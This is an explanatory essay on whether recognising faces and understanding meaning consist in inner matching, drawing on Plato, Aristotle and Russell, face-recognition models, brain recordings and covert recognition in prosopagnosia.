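# Whether recognition and understanding are inner matching, and what outputs can show about them

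## What is being asked about recognition and understanding?

To recognise someone is to know who they are on meeting them, as when a woman sees a man step off a train and knows he is a friend she last saw twenty years ago. To understand something is to grasp what it means or how it works, as when she follows the announcement that his connection will be late. Both seem to happen in the mind, where other people cannot see them. On a very old account of recognition, the mind keeps a likeness of the friend and compares the new arrival with it. On a related account of understanding, some inner state behind a person's words makes the difference between meaning them and merely producing them. Psychologists have built detailed models on the first idea, while the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) argued that both ideas misdescribe recognition and understanding.

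### Kinds of recognition

When Ruth recognizes her friend Daniel, she knows who he is, which is more than finding him familiar. Psychologists illustrate the difference with George Mandler's example of a passenger who sees the local butcher on a bus and feels sure of knowing him but cannot say from where. That feeling need not come from a stored record of the butcher. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* notes that researchers have suggested since the early 1980s that familiarity can have indirect sources, including how easily the viewer processes the face. Words can also feel familiar in this way. People who have studied a list of words later rate fragments of those words as more familiar than fragments of other words, even when they cannot complete them. *Detecting a familiar person behind the surgical mask* applies a variant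 of that method to faces behind masks and sunglasses.

MacKenzie and Donaldson (2016), in *Elements of person knowledge*, tested whether knowing who someone is can be separated from finding their face familiar. Twenty young adults saw 200 famous faces for half a second each and answered "identify", "familiar" or "unknown". They were to answer "identify" only if they could give a name or another fact that singled the person out. Participants often answered "familiar", which gave an average of 42 usable trials each, against 50 for "identify". These answers came about a quarter of a second later than the other two. Scalp electrodes recorded a difference between identified and merely familiar faces from about half a second after the face appeared, and a second experiment with 400 faces found it again. The signal expected to distinguish familiar faces from unknown ones was weak in the first experiment.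 The study is therefore better evidence that knowing who someone is differs from merely finding them familiar than it is for a brain signature of familiarity.

Identity can even part company with looks. "I recognize A's sister. I am surprised by her beard," runs one dream report in *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu*. The dreamer has no doubt who the figure is, although the face does not fit. (Whether that counts as recognising anyone is a fair question, since a sleeper has met nobody.)

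Telling two faces apart is different again, and Ruth can do it with strangers. She sees that the guard and the man selling coffee are two people without knowing either. This is harder with photographs. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* describes a 2011 card-sorting experiment in which Jenkins and colleagues gave people a pile of varied photographs of two Dutch celebrities. British participants, who did not know the celebrities, mistook pictures of one person for pictures of several. Dutch participants, who knew them, sorted the photographs perfectly into two piles.

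Ruth may also see that Daniel looks sad, and she could see that in a stranger too. These tasks differ, but it is less clear whether the brain uses separate processes for them. Young, Newcombe and colleagues (1993), in *Face perception after brain injury*, tested former service personnel to find out whether recognising familiar faces, matching unfamiliar ones and reading expressions depend on separate routes. Parry (1991), in *Examination of the role of movement in brain-injured patients' processing*, had found four patients who each did badly on just one of the three. But people without brain injury showed similar differences, and Parry concluded that only much larger impairments would support separate routes. Expression can also affect judgements of identity. Participants in *Expressive Faces Confuse Identity* sometimes mistook two people for one, and the errors varied with how expressive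 the faces were, though the pictures showed only two people.

### Kinds of understanding

"Understand" applies to at least as many kinds of thing. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, quotes a list by the philosopher Catherine Elgin that includes rules, reasons, tools, pictures, words and equations, and adds that these ordinarily combine into an understanding of a subject. At the station, Ruth understands the word "connection" as railways use it. She also understands the sentence "The connection will leave from platform two", which takes more than knowing each word, since the same words in another order could mean something else or nothing. She understands the rule that her cheap ticket is not valid before half past nine, and part of understanding it is being able to apply it when its wording doesn't directly settle the case, as with a train due at 9.20 that leaves at 9.35. If she worked in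 the timetable office, she might also understand the railway.

Philosophers have treated these cases unevenly. For sentences, an obvious proposal is that understanding what someone says is just knowing what they have said. *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding* (Longworth, 2010) sets out several alternatives so that nobody accepts this proposal only because they know of no others. Grimm mostly sets language aside and works with three sentences about a woman called Mary.

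Saying that Mary understands that her class starts in an hour means little more than saying she knows it. Understanding the New York subway takes more than knowing facts about it, because a person may know many of them and still not know how its parts depend on one another. The remaining case is understanding why something happened, such as why a neighbour's coffee spilled. If a reliable witness tells Mary that a knee jostled the table, she knows the cause, but she may still be unable to say whether the coffee would also have spilled after a harder knock, or with no knock at all. Grimm associates understanding why with the ability to answer such questions.

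Understanding also has its own feeling, the sudden "aha". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Bad explanations can produce plenty of it, as conspiracy theories do.

### The matching account from Plato to Russell

On the matching account, to recognise something is to compare a present impression with a stored representation and find that they agree. Van Rysewyk (2008), in *The Translucent Face*, calls this the dominant model in philosophies of recognition, to contrast it with a model drawn from Wittgenstein. He traces it from Plato through Aristotle to Bertrand Russell. That lineage exists, but it is less direct than he suggests.

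In Plato's *Theaetetus* (Harold Fowler's 1921 translation), Socrates supposes, for the sake of argument, that the soul contains a block of wax. Perceptions and thoughts leave imprints in it as signet rings do, and a person remembers a thing for as long as its imprint lasts. To recognise someone is to fit the present sight of him to the imprint he left. Socrates uses the wax mainly to explain mistakes. A man who knows both Theodorus and Theaetetus sees them at a distance and, in his hurry, fits each sight to the other's imprint, like someone putting his shoes on the wrong feet. Socrates then raises a mistake that the model cannot explain. People who add five and seven in their heads sometimes get eleven, though they are not perceiving anything that they could fit to the wrong imprint.

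In *On Memory and Reminiscence*, written around 350 BC (J. I. Beare's translation appeared in 1930), Aristotle keeps the comparison with a seal, saying that perception stamps a sort of picture into the perceiver. The stamp does not take on everyone. In the very young it is like pressing a seal into running water, and in others the surface is too worn or too hard. Aristotle then asks how a person who has only the impression before the mind can remember the absent thing that caused it. He answers that one can look at a painted panel as a painted figure or as a likeness of Koriskos, an acquaintance who is not in the room. An impression can likewise serve as a mere thought or as a reminder of something else. People can mistake either one for the other. Some have a genuine memory and doubt that it is one, while Antipheron of Oreus took his imaginings for things that had happened to him. Aristotle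 is explaining how people remember what is absent, so his account includes a stored likeness but no act of comparing it with a face that is present.

In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell (1921) points out that it is hard to see how anyone could find out by comparison that a memory image is a copy, because a person cannot bring back the past sensation to compare with it. Clearness is not an adequate test, since a tired man may picture a friend's face vividly but horribly distorted, and distrust the image. Russell's answer is that people trust the parts of an image that feel familiar. This feeling comes in degrees and can be stronger for some parts of an imagined face than for others. Other feelings make the image seem to be of something past.

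Familiarity thus marks an image as a trustworthy copy. On Russell's view, a further feeling of belief, which he puts into the words "this happened", separates remembering from imagining. He holds that familiarity alone does not make an image a memory or give knowledge of the past, since a horse may have the same feeling when it returns to its stable. Van Rysewyk conflates the two feelings when he attributes to Russell the view that familiarity turns an image into a memory-image.

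Russell assumes even less in his account of recognition. In one sense, to recognise a cat is to know that it is a cat, which need only involve a habit of linking the sight with the word "cat" or the thought of purring. In another sense, it is to know that one has met the thing before. Russell takes this to be a belief, roughly "This has existed before", which is strictly false unless "this" is understood loosely. A friend's face is never quite the same on two occasions, but common sense counts the two appearances as one man because "Hullo, Jones!" is the right response to both.

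Of the three, only Plato's wax has every part of the matching account: something perceived, something stored, and an act of fitting one to the other. Psychologists have since adopted the same pattern. According to MacKenzie and Donaldson, cognitive models of face perception share the claim that recognition occurs when incoming sensory information matches a unique memory representation.

### What it is, what causes it, what shows it

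That last statement could answer any of three questions, and much of the dispute depends on which one is meant. The first is what Ruth's recognising Daniel consists in, which philosophers call the constitutive question. The second is what causes her ability to recognise him, and the third is what entitles the bystanders to say that she has recognised him.

Russell's lecture gives the three questions different answers. Recognition in his second sense consists in a belief. Two occasions together cause it, since a first meeting produces no recognition and a later one produces it only because of the first. As for what shows it, he warns that behaviour due to past experience does not prove knowledge of the past. For example, a man who recites a poem has not shown that he remembers any occasion on which he read it.

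The answers also differ in the platform example. Ruth calls out "Daniel!" and waves, and the people beside her conclude that she has recognised him. They have good grounds but could be wrong, because she may have read the name on his suitcase. If she had recognised him but hidden behind a newspaper, they would have had no grounds for that conclusion. The causes of her recognising him include several years of seeing him every day, working eyes and an undamaged brain. A complete list of those causes would not settle what her recognising him is. For instance, one person could accept that some matching process in Ruth's brain enables her to recognise Daniel but deny that recognising him consists in that process. Another could hold that the process is the recognising, and the two could still agree about every experiment.

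Four terms help distinguish these positions. A representation is a state inside a person or system that carries information about something and that the rest of the system uses because it carries that information. A car's fuel gauge is a simple case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to distinguish the vehicle of a belief from its object, because the driver reads the gauge but forms a belief about the petrol. Aristotle's puzzle about Koriskos concerned this same difference.

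A disposition is a standing readiness to act or react in a certain way when the occasion arises. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. Ruth had the ability to recognise Daniel throughout the twenty years she didn't see him, including while she slept. An inner process is an event or state, conscious or not, that according to a theory underlies the behaviour and is the recognising or understanding itself.

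A process is subpersonal if it belongs to the workings of a part of a person, such as a brain area, and not to anything the person does or experiences. The change in voltage that MacKenzie and Donaldson measured is subpersonal, whereas recognising Daniel is something Ruth does. The matching account can put the comparison at either level. The level matters because Ruth could notice and describe a picture she consults, but a match between patterns of activity in her visual system could occur without her knowing.

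Until recently, only people could name a person from their face or answer a question in plain language, and listeners rarely had reason to ask how they arrived at a right answer. Software now does both, and anyone who relies on it has to decide whether a correct name or a fluent reply is evidence of recognition or understanding, or shows only that the software can produce such outputs.

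## How do psychologists and neuroscientists explain the recognition of a face?

Most research on face recognition goes back to a diagram that the psychologists Vicki Bruce and Andy Young published in 1986. It divides Ruth's recognition of Daniel into steps, each with its own component. Later researchers have reworked nearly every part of the diagram, and some have replaced the comparison at its centre with processes that look much less like comparing.

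### From a face to a name

In the first step, structural encoding, Ruth's visual system turns the light from the platform into descriptions of a face. Some describe the face as she sees it at that moment, and others leave out passing details such as its expression. They go to her face recognition units, one for each face she knows. Each unit stores a description of its face and becomes active when any view of that face appears. The unit for Daniel's face activates his person identity node, which stands for Daniel and not for his looks, so his voice or written name can activate it too. This node gives Ruth access to what she knows about him, such as where he used to work. She retrieves his name last, from a separate store.

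The model also has separate components for expressions and lip movements. For strangers, it has "directed visual processing", a deliberate inspection that lets Ruth compare the guard with the man selling coffee although she has a recognition unit for neither. Young (2018), in *Faces, people and the brain*, calls the model "rather baroque" and traces its recognition units to John Morton's model of word recognition, in which each known word has its own unit. Young also traces the separate route for strangers to theories of reading, which distinguish known words from nonwords such as "plint" that a reader has to sound out.

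Matching in this model means comparing a description of the face in view with a stored description. The more closely they resemble each other, the stronger the signal from the recognition unit. This resembles Plato's wax, except that the fit comes in degrees and the stored item is an abstract description instead of the imprint of one occasion. The comparison is also subpersonal, meaning that Ruth herself does not make it.

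### The error that nobody recorded

The order of the steps came partly from a study of everyday mistakes. In 1985 Young, Dennis Hay and Andrew Ellis asked 22 people to spend eight weeks recording their errors and difficulties in recognising people (Psychology Explains the World, *A Diary Study of Face Recognition*). *I recognise your name but I can't remember your face* (Burton, Jenkins and Robertson, 2019) puts the total at over 900 errors. Sometimes a diarist found a person familiar but could remember nothing else about them, like Mandler's passenger with the butcher, and sometimes a diarist remembered a good deal about a person but not their name. No diarist recorded remembering a person's name but nothing else about them.

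A sequence of steps would produce this pattern. If the process stops early, the person has only a feeling of familiarity, and if it stops later, the person knows who the face belongs to but can't name them. The process cannot reach the name without first reaching that knowledge. If faces had a direct link to names, separate from their link to other facts, people should sometimes recall a name and nothing else.

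Diaries contain only the errors that people notice and write down, so researchers had to test for the missing error in the laboratory. In *Routes through the Face Recognition System*, Hay, Young and Ellis (1991) showed people famous and unfamiliar faces and asked whether each was familiar, what they knew about the person, and what the person was called. In the first experiment, people gave only the kinds of response that the sequence allows, and a second experiment also supported successive stages. Other experiments support the sequence by showing that people retrieve a person's occupation faster than the name, and learn that a man is a baker more easily than that he is called Baker.

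Burton and colleagues doubt the common belief that names are harder to remember than faces. They had 24 students study 40 unfamiliar faces with names, then asked which faces and which names the students had seen before. The students were right about 85% of names and 73% of faces when the photographs were the same ones they had studied. With new photographs of the same people, accuracy for faces fell to 64%. In everyday life people have to recall a name but only have to recognise a face, which makes names seem harder to remember than they are. This doesn't explain the absence of errors in which people recall someone's name but not their occupation, because they have to recall both.

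Brain injuries provide separate evidence that knowing a face is distinct from knowing a person. People with acquired prosopagnosia, a loss of face recognition after brain damage, may fail to recognise close relatives by sight but still know them by voice or name. Other patients, usually with damage further forward in the temporal lobes, no longer know who people are from face, voice or name. Damage to the face recognition units, or to their input, should produce the first pattern, and damage to the identity nodes or the knowledge behind them should produce the second.

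The model did less well on expressions. Bruce and Young expected to find patients with the reverse of prosopagnosia, who would have trouble with every facial expression but not with emotion in the voice. But a patient known as DR, whose surgery for epilepsy had damaged the amygdala on both sides of her brain, had particular difficulty with fear and anger, in voices as well as faces. Young accepts that the original contrast was partly a misrepresentation.

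### Spreading activation

Burton, Bruce and Johnston (1990), in *Understanding face recognition with an interactive activation model*, turned the 1986 model into a computer simulation, which had to specify what the arrows in a diagram can leave vague. The simulation is a network of simple units. *From pixels to people*, by Burton, Bruce and Hancock, describes how these are grouped into pools: face recognition units, person identity nodes, and units for facts such as "actor" or "British". Links between pools are excitatory, so activity in Daniel's face unit activates his identity node, which activates the facts about him. Links within a pool are inhibitory, so activity in his identity node lowers the activation of everyone else's. All these links work in both directions.

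Each unit has a level of activation, *a*, which changes in small steps. When the unit's net input *n* is positive, the standard rule for such networks changes the activation at each step by

Δ*a* = (*M* − *a*)*n* − *d*(*a* − *r*)

where *M* is the highest level the unit can reach, *r* is its resting level and *d* is the rate of decay. The first term pushes the unit towards its ceiling, by less and less as it gets closer. The second pulls it back towards rest. A negative input pushes the unit down towards its lowest level instead.

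When any identity node reaches a set level of activation, the simulation reports that the person is familiar. Activation spreads onward even before a node reaches that level, so the threshold only determines when the report comes. In this network, then, a match occurs when a node's activation reaches the threshold. No component compares the sight of Daniel with a record of him.

The best evidence for the network comes from priming, the effect of one stimulus on how quickly people respond to a later one. People recognise Oliver Hardy's face as familiar faster if they have just seen Stan Laurel's. In the simulation, Laurel's face activates his identity node and the facts about him, many of which are also facts about Hardy. Some activation flows from those shared facts to Hardy's node, which then needs less activation from his face to reach the threshold for recognition. Laurel's printed name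 should have the same effect because it activates the same node, and the effect should disappear if other people's faces are shown in between. Experiments have confirmed both predictions.

Seeing Hardy's own face also speeds up recognising him later, but this effect is still present after twenty minutes, and reading his name does not produce it. In the network, it comes from a strengthened link between his face unit and his identity node, which his name does not use. One mechanism thus explains why the first kind of priming passes from names to faces but fades quickly, while the second lasts but is limited to faces. A comparison with a stored picture would not obviously explain either pattern. *Understanding covert recognition*, by Burton, Young and colleagues, reports that altering one set of connections makes the network imitate a patient who responds to familiar faces in indirect tests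 without recognising them.

The simulation also drops the separate last step for names and puts them in the same pool as other facts about a person. Other researchers have objected and would put names elsewhere. The diary study therefore supports a separate store for names less firmly than it supports the claim that names are harder to retrieve than other facts.

### Faces as points in a space

The 1990 network starts with a face recognition unit already active, so it doesn't explain how seeing the face on the platform activates Daniel's unit. Tim Valentine's idea of face space, from 1991, addresses that earlier step. Valentine treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, which might include the length of the face or the distance between the eyes. Similar faces lie close together. In the simplest version, the distance between two faces is the ordinary straight-line distance,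 found by squaring their difference on each dimension, adding the squares and taking the square root.

Typical faces cluster near the centre of this space, and unusual ones lie further out with few neighbours. A glimpse never places a face exactly, and a small error is more likely to cause a mistaken identity near the centre, where other faces are close by. This would explain why people recognise distinctive faces more easily, and why a caricature, which moves a face outwards, can help. The dimensions also suit the faces a person grew up seeing, so faces of another race can be bunched together and easy to confuse.

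Valentine considered two ways of storing the points. One records a face's direction and distance from an average face, and the other records only where it lies relative to other known faces. Either way, matching again means comparing the position of the face in view with stored positions and finding the nearest.

Burton, Bruce and Hancock connected a space of this sort to their network and took its dimensions from photographs. They used principal components analysis, which finds a small number of patterns that can be added together in different amounts to approximate a large set of images. For faces, these patterns look like ghostly faces and are called eigenfaces. This reduces a photograph of 50 by 66 pixels, or 3,300 numbers, to 50 numbers that give the amount of each eigenface. The modellers then kept only the sign of each number, so each face became a row of 50 pluses and minuses.

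The researchers photographed 50 young men with neutral expressions and gave each man a face recognition unit in a network. Every unit received the same 50 inputs. The link from an input to a man's unit was +1 if his neutral photograph had a positive sign on that input, and −1 if it had a negative sign. Suppose a new photograph is also represented by 50 values of +1 or −1. Each sign that agrees with the man's neutral photograph adds one to his unit's total input, and each sign that disagrees subtracts one, so 45 agreements and 5 disagreements give 40. This total measures how similar the two photographs are, although no part of the network looks up the old one. The man's stored description exists only as the pattern of links into his unit. Whether this counts as comparing depends on whether a comparison needs two items that exist separately, or only a result that varies with how well they agree.

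The modellers tested the network on 136 further photographs of the same men with other expressions. It identified the right man in 113 of them (83%), and in 129 (95%) when the modellers first reshaped every face to the same outline. Adding either the man's correct forename or one correct fact about him corrected all seven remaining errors, and a wrong name or fact caused no errors on ten faces the network already recognised. The network also behaved a little like people, though nobody had designed it to do so in this respect. Faces that volunteers had rated distinctive with the hair hidden tended to reach the familiarity threshold in fewer steps. The correlation was modest (−0.31), and it was not statistically reliable for ratings made with the hair showing.

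These results are good, but the test was easy. All the photographs were full-face, the modellers marked 31 points on each by hand before reshaping it, and nobody in the set had changed their hair or aged twenty years.

### What familiarity changes

Photographs of a face vary far more outside the laboratory. In the card-sorting experiment that Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) reported in *Variability in photos of the same face*, British viewers typically sorted forty photographs of two Dutch celebrities into seven to nine piles, while Dutch viewers made two. When later experimenters told people who did not know the faces that there were only two identities, many of them sorted the photographs perfectly. The photographs therefore contained enough information to be sorted correctly, but viewers who did not know the faces had lacked a reason to treat such different pictures as one person.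 Young and Burton, in *Recognizing faces*, accordingly question the common assumption that most people are good at recognising faces.

The card sorting is a problem for a space in which each person is a single point. Photographs of one man taken in different lighting, with different lenses or when he is in different moods fall at different points, sometimes closer to photographs of someone else. Laurence, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *What happens to our representation of identity as familiar faces age?*, note that face space was a theory of telling faces apart and ignored how much one person's looks vary. The 1986 model allowed for that variation because a face recognition unit responds to any view of its face, but it did not specify what such a unit could contain.

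In 2005, Mike Burton and colleagues proposed that people might store a familiar face as an average of its appearances, which would improve with every meeting. Averaging many photographs of one person cancels out shadows and expressions, which differ between pictures, and keeps whatever stays the same. Some evidence supports this proposal. Computer models sorted new photographs of a person more accurately after learning an average than after learning the separate photographs, and people identify an average more quickly than a single picture. Recognition would then involve comparing a face with one stored item. This is the modern proposal closest to the wax block, with many impressions pressed into the same place.

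However, an average discards information that people seem to keep. After briefly seeing four photographs of one person, viewers will say they saw the average of the four, which was not shown, but they also recognise the four real ones. Each person's face may also vary in its own way, and knowing how it varies would help in recognising it. Some newer computer models learn from varied photographs to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. In these models a match is a trained response, because learning has changed how the model processes a face before any stored record could be used. A new picture of Daniel is therefore placed near the old ones.

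Laurence and colleagues tested whether people store one representation of a face for all its ages or several. Their 43 participants, whose average age was 67, saw celebrities who had grown old alongside them. If the young Paul McCartney and the old one had separate face recognition units, a photograph of the young McCartney should speed up recognition of the old one less than an old photograph would, because it would strengthen the link for the young face instead. Young and old photographs helped equally. A second experiment, which measured how staring at one face alters the look of the next, also found no effect of age. The simplest interpretation is that people have one representation for all ages, but other researchers have argued for several, each covering a stretch of life.

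Participants in those experiments had watched McCartney age, but Ruth has not seen Daniel for twenty years. In an older study closer to her case, people were remarkably accurate at matching yearbook portraits of former classmates to photographs taken about 25 years later.

Some changes impair recognition even of familiar faces. Chapman, Hawkins-Elder and Susilo (2018), in *How robust is familiar face recognition?*, registered their predictions in advance and showed 124 students a stream of more than a thousand celebrity faces, for half a second each. The students pressed a key whenever a person appeared again. Half the students saw the same photograph the second time, and half saw a different one.

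| | Same photograph | Different photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar faces detected | 73.8% | 50.1% |
| Unfamiliar faces detected | 35.0% | 16.1% |

Using a new photograph lowered detection of celebrities the students knew by about 24 percentage points, though the researchers had expected it to make little difference. This drop was slightly larger than the one for strangers, but smaller as a share of the faces detected. The task also required the students to remember having seen someone a few minutes earlier, so a student could recognize Brad Pitt but forget that he had already appeared. The result is a reason not to call familiar face recognition immune to changes in the picture, but it is weaker evidence about whether people can tell who is in front of them.

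### Which cells respond to whom

Brain recordings show that familiarity matters early in the response to a face. In *A neural marker of the human face identity familiarity effect*, Yan, Volfart and Rossion (2023) showed 14 people six photographs a second. Four out of every five were varied pictures of one person, and the fifth showed somebody else. If the brain registers the change of person, it should respond 1.2 times a second, and scalp electrodes picked up a rhythm at that rate. The rhythm was 3.4 times larger for famous faces than for strangers' faces. The response to familiar faces began about 180 milliseconds after a face appeared, well before the half-second mark at which brain activity differed between identified and merely familiar faces in MacKenzie and Donaldson's recordings. In a further participant who had great difficulty recognising faces, the rhythm for famous faces was undetectable.

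Locating the parts of Bruce and Young's diagram in the brain has proved harder. Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Halchenko and colleagues (2017), in *The neural representation of personally familiar and unfamiliar faces*, scanned 33 people as they looked at four friends and four strangers. The researchers trained a computer program on the brain activity for six of the faces, and it could then classify the other two as friends or strangers. Since it had not been trained on those two, it must have used something that friends' faces have in common. Other programs could identify which friend, or which stranger, a participant was looking at. Both kinds of program used activity from overlapping sets of regions, so familiarity and identity do not each have a separate place in the brain.

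Single cells give a finer picture, and much of it comes from macaques, which have several small patches of brain that respond mainly to faces. Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, recorded from 205 cells in these patches while monkeys looked at 2,000 computer-generated faces. Each face had 50 coordinates, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, much as in face space. A typical cell's firing rate rose steadily along one direction in the space and ignored the directions at right angles to it. In symbols,

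rate = *c* + **w** · **x**

where **x** is the face's list of coordinates, **w** is the cell's preferred direction and *c* is a constant. Two faces that look quite different can therefore drive a cell equally, provided they lie at the same position along its direction. No single cell identifies a face, but about 200 of them together fixed its position well enough for the researchers to reconstruct it closely.

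The cells measure faces without matching them to anything, and they did so even though the monkeys had no reason to know anyone in the set. A system that only measured faces could describe Daniel's face in detail without recognising him.

Cells deeper in the human brain behave very differently. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients through electrodes that surgeons had implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. Of 993 units recorded (some single neurons, others small groups), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied pictures of one particular person, place or thing. One fired at pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston. Another fired at pictures of Halle Berry, including a drawing, and at her written name.

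These cells resemble person identity nodes more than face recognition units, since they also respond to a printed name, which has no face in it. Nobody is born with a cell for Halle Berry, so the response must be learned, and matching here is another trained response. The recordings don't establish that each cell responds to only one person. The patients saw only about a hundred different subjects in a session, and a cell that fired at one of them might also fire at other people the researchers never showed.

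Something should link the cells that measure a seen face with memory of the person. Sofia Landi and colleagues (2021) reported a candidate in *A fast link between face perception and memory in the temporal pole*. In macaques, they found cells near the front tip of the temporal lobe that responded to the faces of individuals the animals knew personally. These cells distinguished the individuals as quickly as an area that handles faces in general. When the researchers gradually sharpened a blurred face, the cells' responses rose unevenly, more like a threshold than the straight-line responses Chang and Tsao found.

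Liang She and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, found a different arrangement in three areas, including the temporal pole. In two of the areas, cells at first responded to familiar and unfamiliar faces along the same directions in face space, but the directions for familiar faces shifted a little later. The same cells thus first measured the face and then responded in a way that depended on having met it before. The shift was much weaker in the temporal pole. The researchers also disputed earlier claims that stronger firing marks a familiar face, because they found no area where response strength was a stable sign of familiarity. Switching off one area left the shift in another unchanged, which suggests that the shift arises within visual cortex rather than coming from the area they switched off.

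The newest human recordings combine the two kinds of code. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding*, showed 22 neurosurgical patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and afterwards asked which celebrities they recognised. In a visual area on the underside of the temporal lobe, activity at 28% of the recording sites that responded to the pictures varied along directions in a space of visual features, as it had in the monkey cells. Familiarity with a face didn't change how closely the activity followed those directions. In the amygdala and hippocampus, where Quian Quiroga and colleagues had found their cells, activity differed more between familiar and unfamiliar faces. Slow rhythms in parts of the two regions were also more closely synchronised at sites that responded to familiarity.

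Li and colleagues call this synchrony a key mechanism, but the effects are small. About 7% of neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus fired differently for familiar faces, and a test of this kind would pick out 5% by chance. The difference in how closely neurons fired in time with the local rhythm was statistically reliable across thousands of measurements, but tiny. When the researchers looked at pairs of areas separately, only one of the four pairs showed a clear link between synchrony and familiarity. Recordings like these also cannot show whether the rhythms help a patient recognise a face or merely accompany recognition.

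### Causes, and the question they leave open

Some causal claims are well supported. Damage to visual areas can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise voices, so those areas contribute something specific to recognising faces rather than voices. Seeing a person in many different conditions changes how the brain processes new views of that person, and the change shows within a fifth of a second. What people know about somebody also affects how quickly they recognise the face, which would not be expected if recognition were a purely visual comparison. The evidence does not establish a single mechanism. Burton's network reproduces the results of the priming experiments with a threshold, while averages and learned variability both explain a good part of the effects of familiarity. Different parts of the brain may well use different mechanisms.

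The remaining question is whether recognising Daniel consists in a single step, such as his identity node crossing its threshold. The modellers set that threshold at 0.45 in the simulation because that value spread the results out conveniently, and they say there was no theoretical reason for any particular value. They treat the crossing as recognition because the network as a whole behaves roughly as people do when they press a key marked "familiar". Li and colleagues likewise decided which faces were familiar by asking the patients. In both cases the researchers already had a way of telling when someone recognises a face, and used it to find out what the inner event was.

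A defender of inner matching can reply that science often discovers the nature of things people could already identify. People could tell water from other liquids long before chemists discovered what it is made of, and the discovery still told them what water is. Recognition may likewise turn out to be a certain kind of brain event, but only if "recognise" names an event whose nature can be discovered. The measurements described here do not show whether it does, because the experiments were designed to find out how people manage to recognise faces.

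## Can the brain match a face that the person does not recognise?

If recognising Daniel were a match in Ruth's brain, she would have recognised him whenever that match occurred, even if she walked past him and sincerely said she had never seen him before. Some people with brain damage seem to be close to Ruth's situation. They say they do not know a face, but their skin responses or reaction times are different for faces they used to know than for unfamiliar ones.

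### Prosopagnosia

People with prosopagnosia have lost the ability to recognise faces. *Prosopagnosia and Topographic Agnosia* (Farah, 2004) describes a patient who mistook his own reflection for a stranger staring at him in his club and asked the steward who it was. He said he could see the eyes, nose and mouth clearly, but they "just don't add up". People with this condition often use clothes or hair to identify others. The damage is usually on the underside of the brain, towards the back, and includes the right hemisphere.

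The loss can be very specific. A man known as WJ took up sheep farming after a series of strokes and came to recognise many of his sheep, but not most people. When researchers tried to teach him names for photographs of sheep and people, he did as well as others with the sheep but badly with the human faces.

It is less clear whether patients still see faces normally. Some get normal scores when they match photographs of strangers, but one took a long time and relied on details such as the hairline. His score dropped markedly when an oval frame covered the hairline. In a survey of 44 published cases, 85% of patients complained of some change in what they saw. A normal score on a matching test therefore doesn't show that the visual part of face recognition is intact.

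### Responses to faces that patients cannot identify

In 1984 Bauer tested a patient, LF, with a method adapted from lie detection. The method measures how well the skin conducts a weak electric current between two fingers. Arousal pushes sweat up the ducts in the skin, which raises conductance even when the hand feels dry. In most people this rise in conductance peaks between one and five seconds after a face appears and is larger if the face is familiar.

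LF looked at faces of celebrities and of his own family, and could not identify any of them. For each face, Bauer gave him five names, one of them correct, and LF chose the correct name no more often than he would have by guessing. But according to *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*, his skin responses separated the correct names from the wrong ones far more accurately than his choices did. Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without awareness*, found large and frequent skin responses in two more patients when they saw people they had once known, and no such responses to strangers. Bauer's result is more informative because a response to the right name depends on whose face it is, not only on whether the face is familiar.

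Reaction times gave similar results. In 1987 De Haan, Young and Newcombe asked a patient, PH, to decide quickly whether a printed name belonged to an actor or a politician, and to ignore the face shown with it. Most people take longer when the face belongs to someone from the other occupation. PH did too, although he was very poor at sorting the faces themselves into actors and politicians. He was also quicker to match two photographs when they showed people he used to know, although he could name none of them. When the researchers taught him names for faces, he remembered more names when they were the right ones.

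In a related task, participants see a face and then a printed name, and decide whether the name is famous. Most people answer faster if the face and the name belong to the same person, and Ellis and Lewis (2001) report that some prosopagnosic patients do too.

Researchers call all these effects covert recognition, although it is disputed whether they amount to recognition. Only some patients show them. Researchers long assumed that people who had been prosopagnosic since childhood could not show them, because they had never formed the normal memories of faces that these effects depend on. Bate and Cook (2012), in *Covert Recognition relies on affective valence in developmental prosopagnosia*, note that later studies have found covert recognition in some of these people.

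### A hidden match or a damaged one

The oldest explanation is that the face recognition system still works but is cut off from awareness. If so, PH's brain completes the match, but he never learns the result. Burton and colleagues placed the fault a step earlier in their network, simulating PH by weakening the links between the face recognition units and the person identity nodes. A familiar face still activates its recognition unit, but too little activity passes to the identity node for it to reach its threshold.

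Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, proposed that the visual system itself is damaged but not destroyed. They trained a network to link patterns for faces with patterns for names and for facts such as occupations, then damaged the part that represented faces. Even when the damaged network named faces poorly or no better than chance, it relearned correct names faster than it learned wrong ones, processed familiar faces faster than unfamiliar ones, and showed both priming and interference.

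Training a network adjusts the strengths of its connections until each face produces the right name. Damage removes some connections, but the rest keep their trained strengths. There may be too few left to produce a name, but they help the network relearn the face's name faster and settle into a stable pattern when it processes a familiar face.

Priming works in a similar way. Suppose a unit has to reach a level of 10 before the network responds to a name, and a familiar face used to raise it to 12. After the damage, the same face raises it only to 4, so the face alone produces no response. But if the printed name then appears, the unit starts from 4 instead of 0 and reaches 10 sooner, so the response comes sooner.

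Healthy people can also show one of these effects. In *Savings in Relearning Face–Name Associations* (1992), Wallace and Farah taught people names for faces and waited six months for them to forget the pairs. The participants then relearned the old pairs more easily than they learned new ones. Presumably they had only a weakened record of the pairs, not a perfect one hidden from awareness. So easier relearning doesn't show that PH's brain completed a match.

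The simulation shows that a single damaged system could produce these results, but it doesn't show that PH's brain is such a system. Young and Burton (1999), in *Simulating face recognition*, objected that Farah's network could reproduce only the data it was created for, whereas their own model, Burton's, usually coped with new tests. The results from Farah's network also concern naming, learning and speed, so they don't explain the skin responses.

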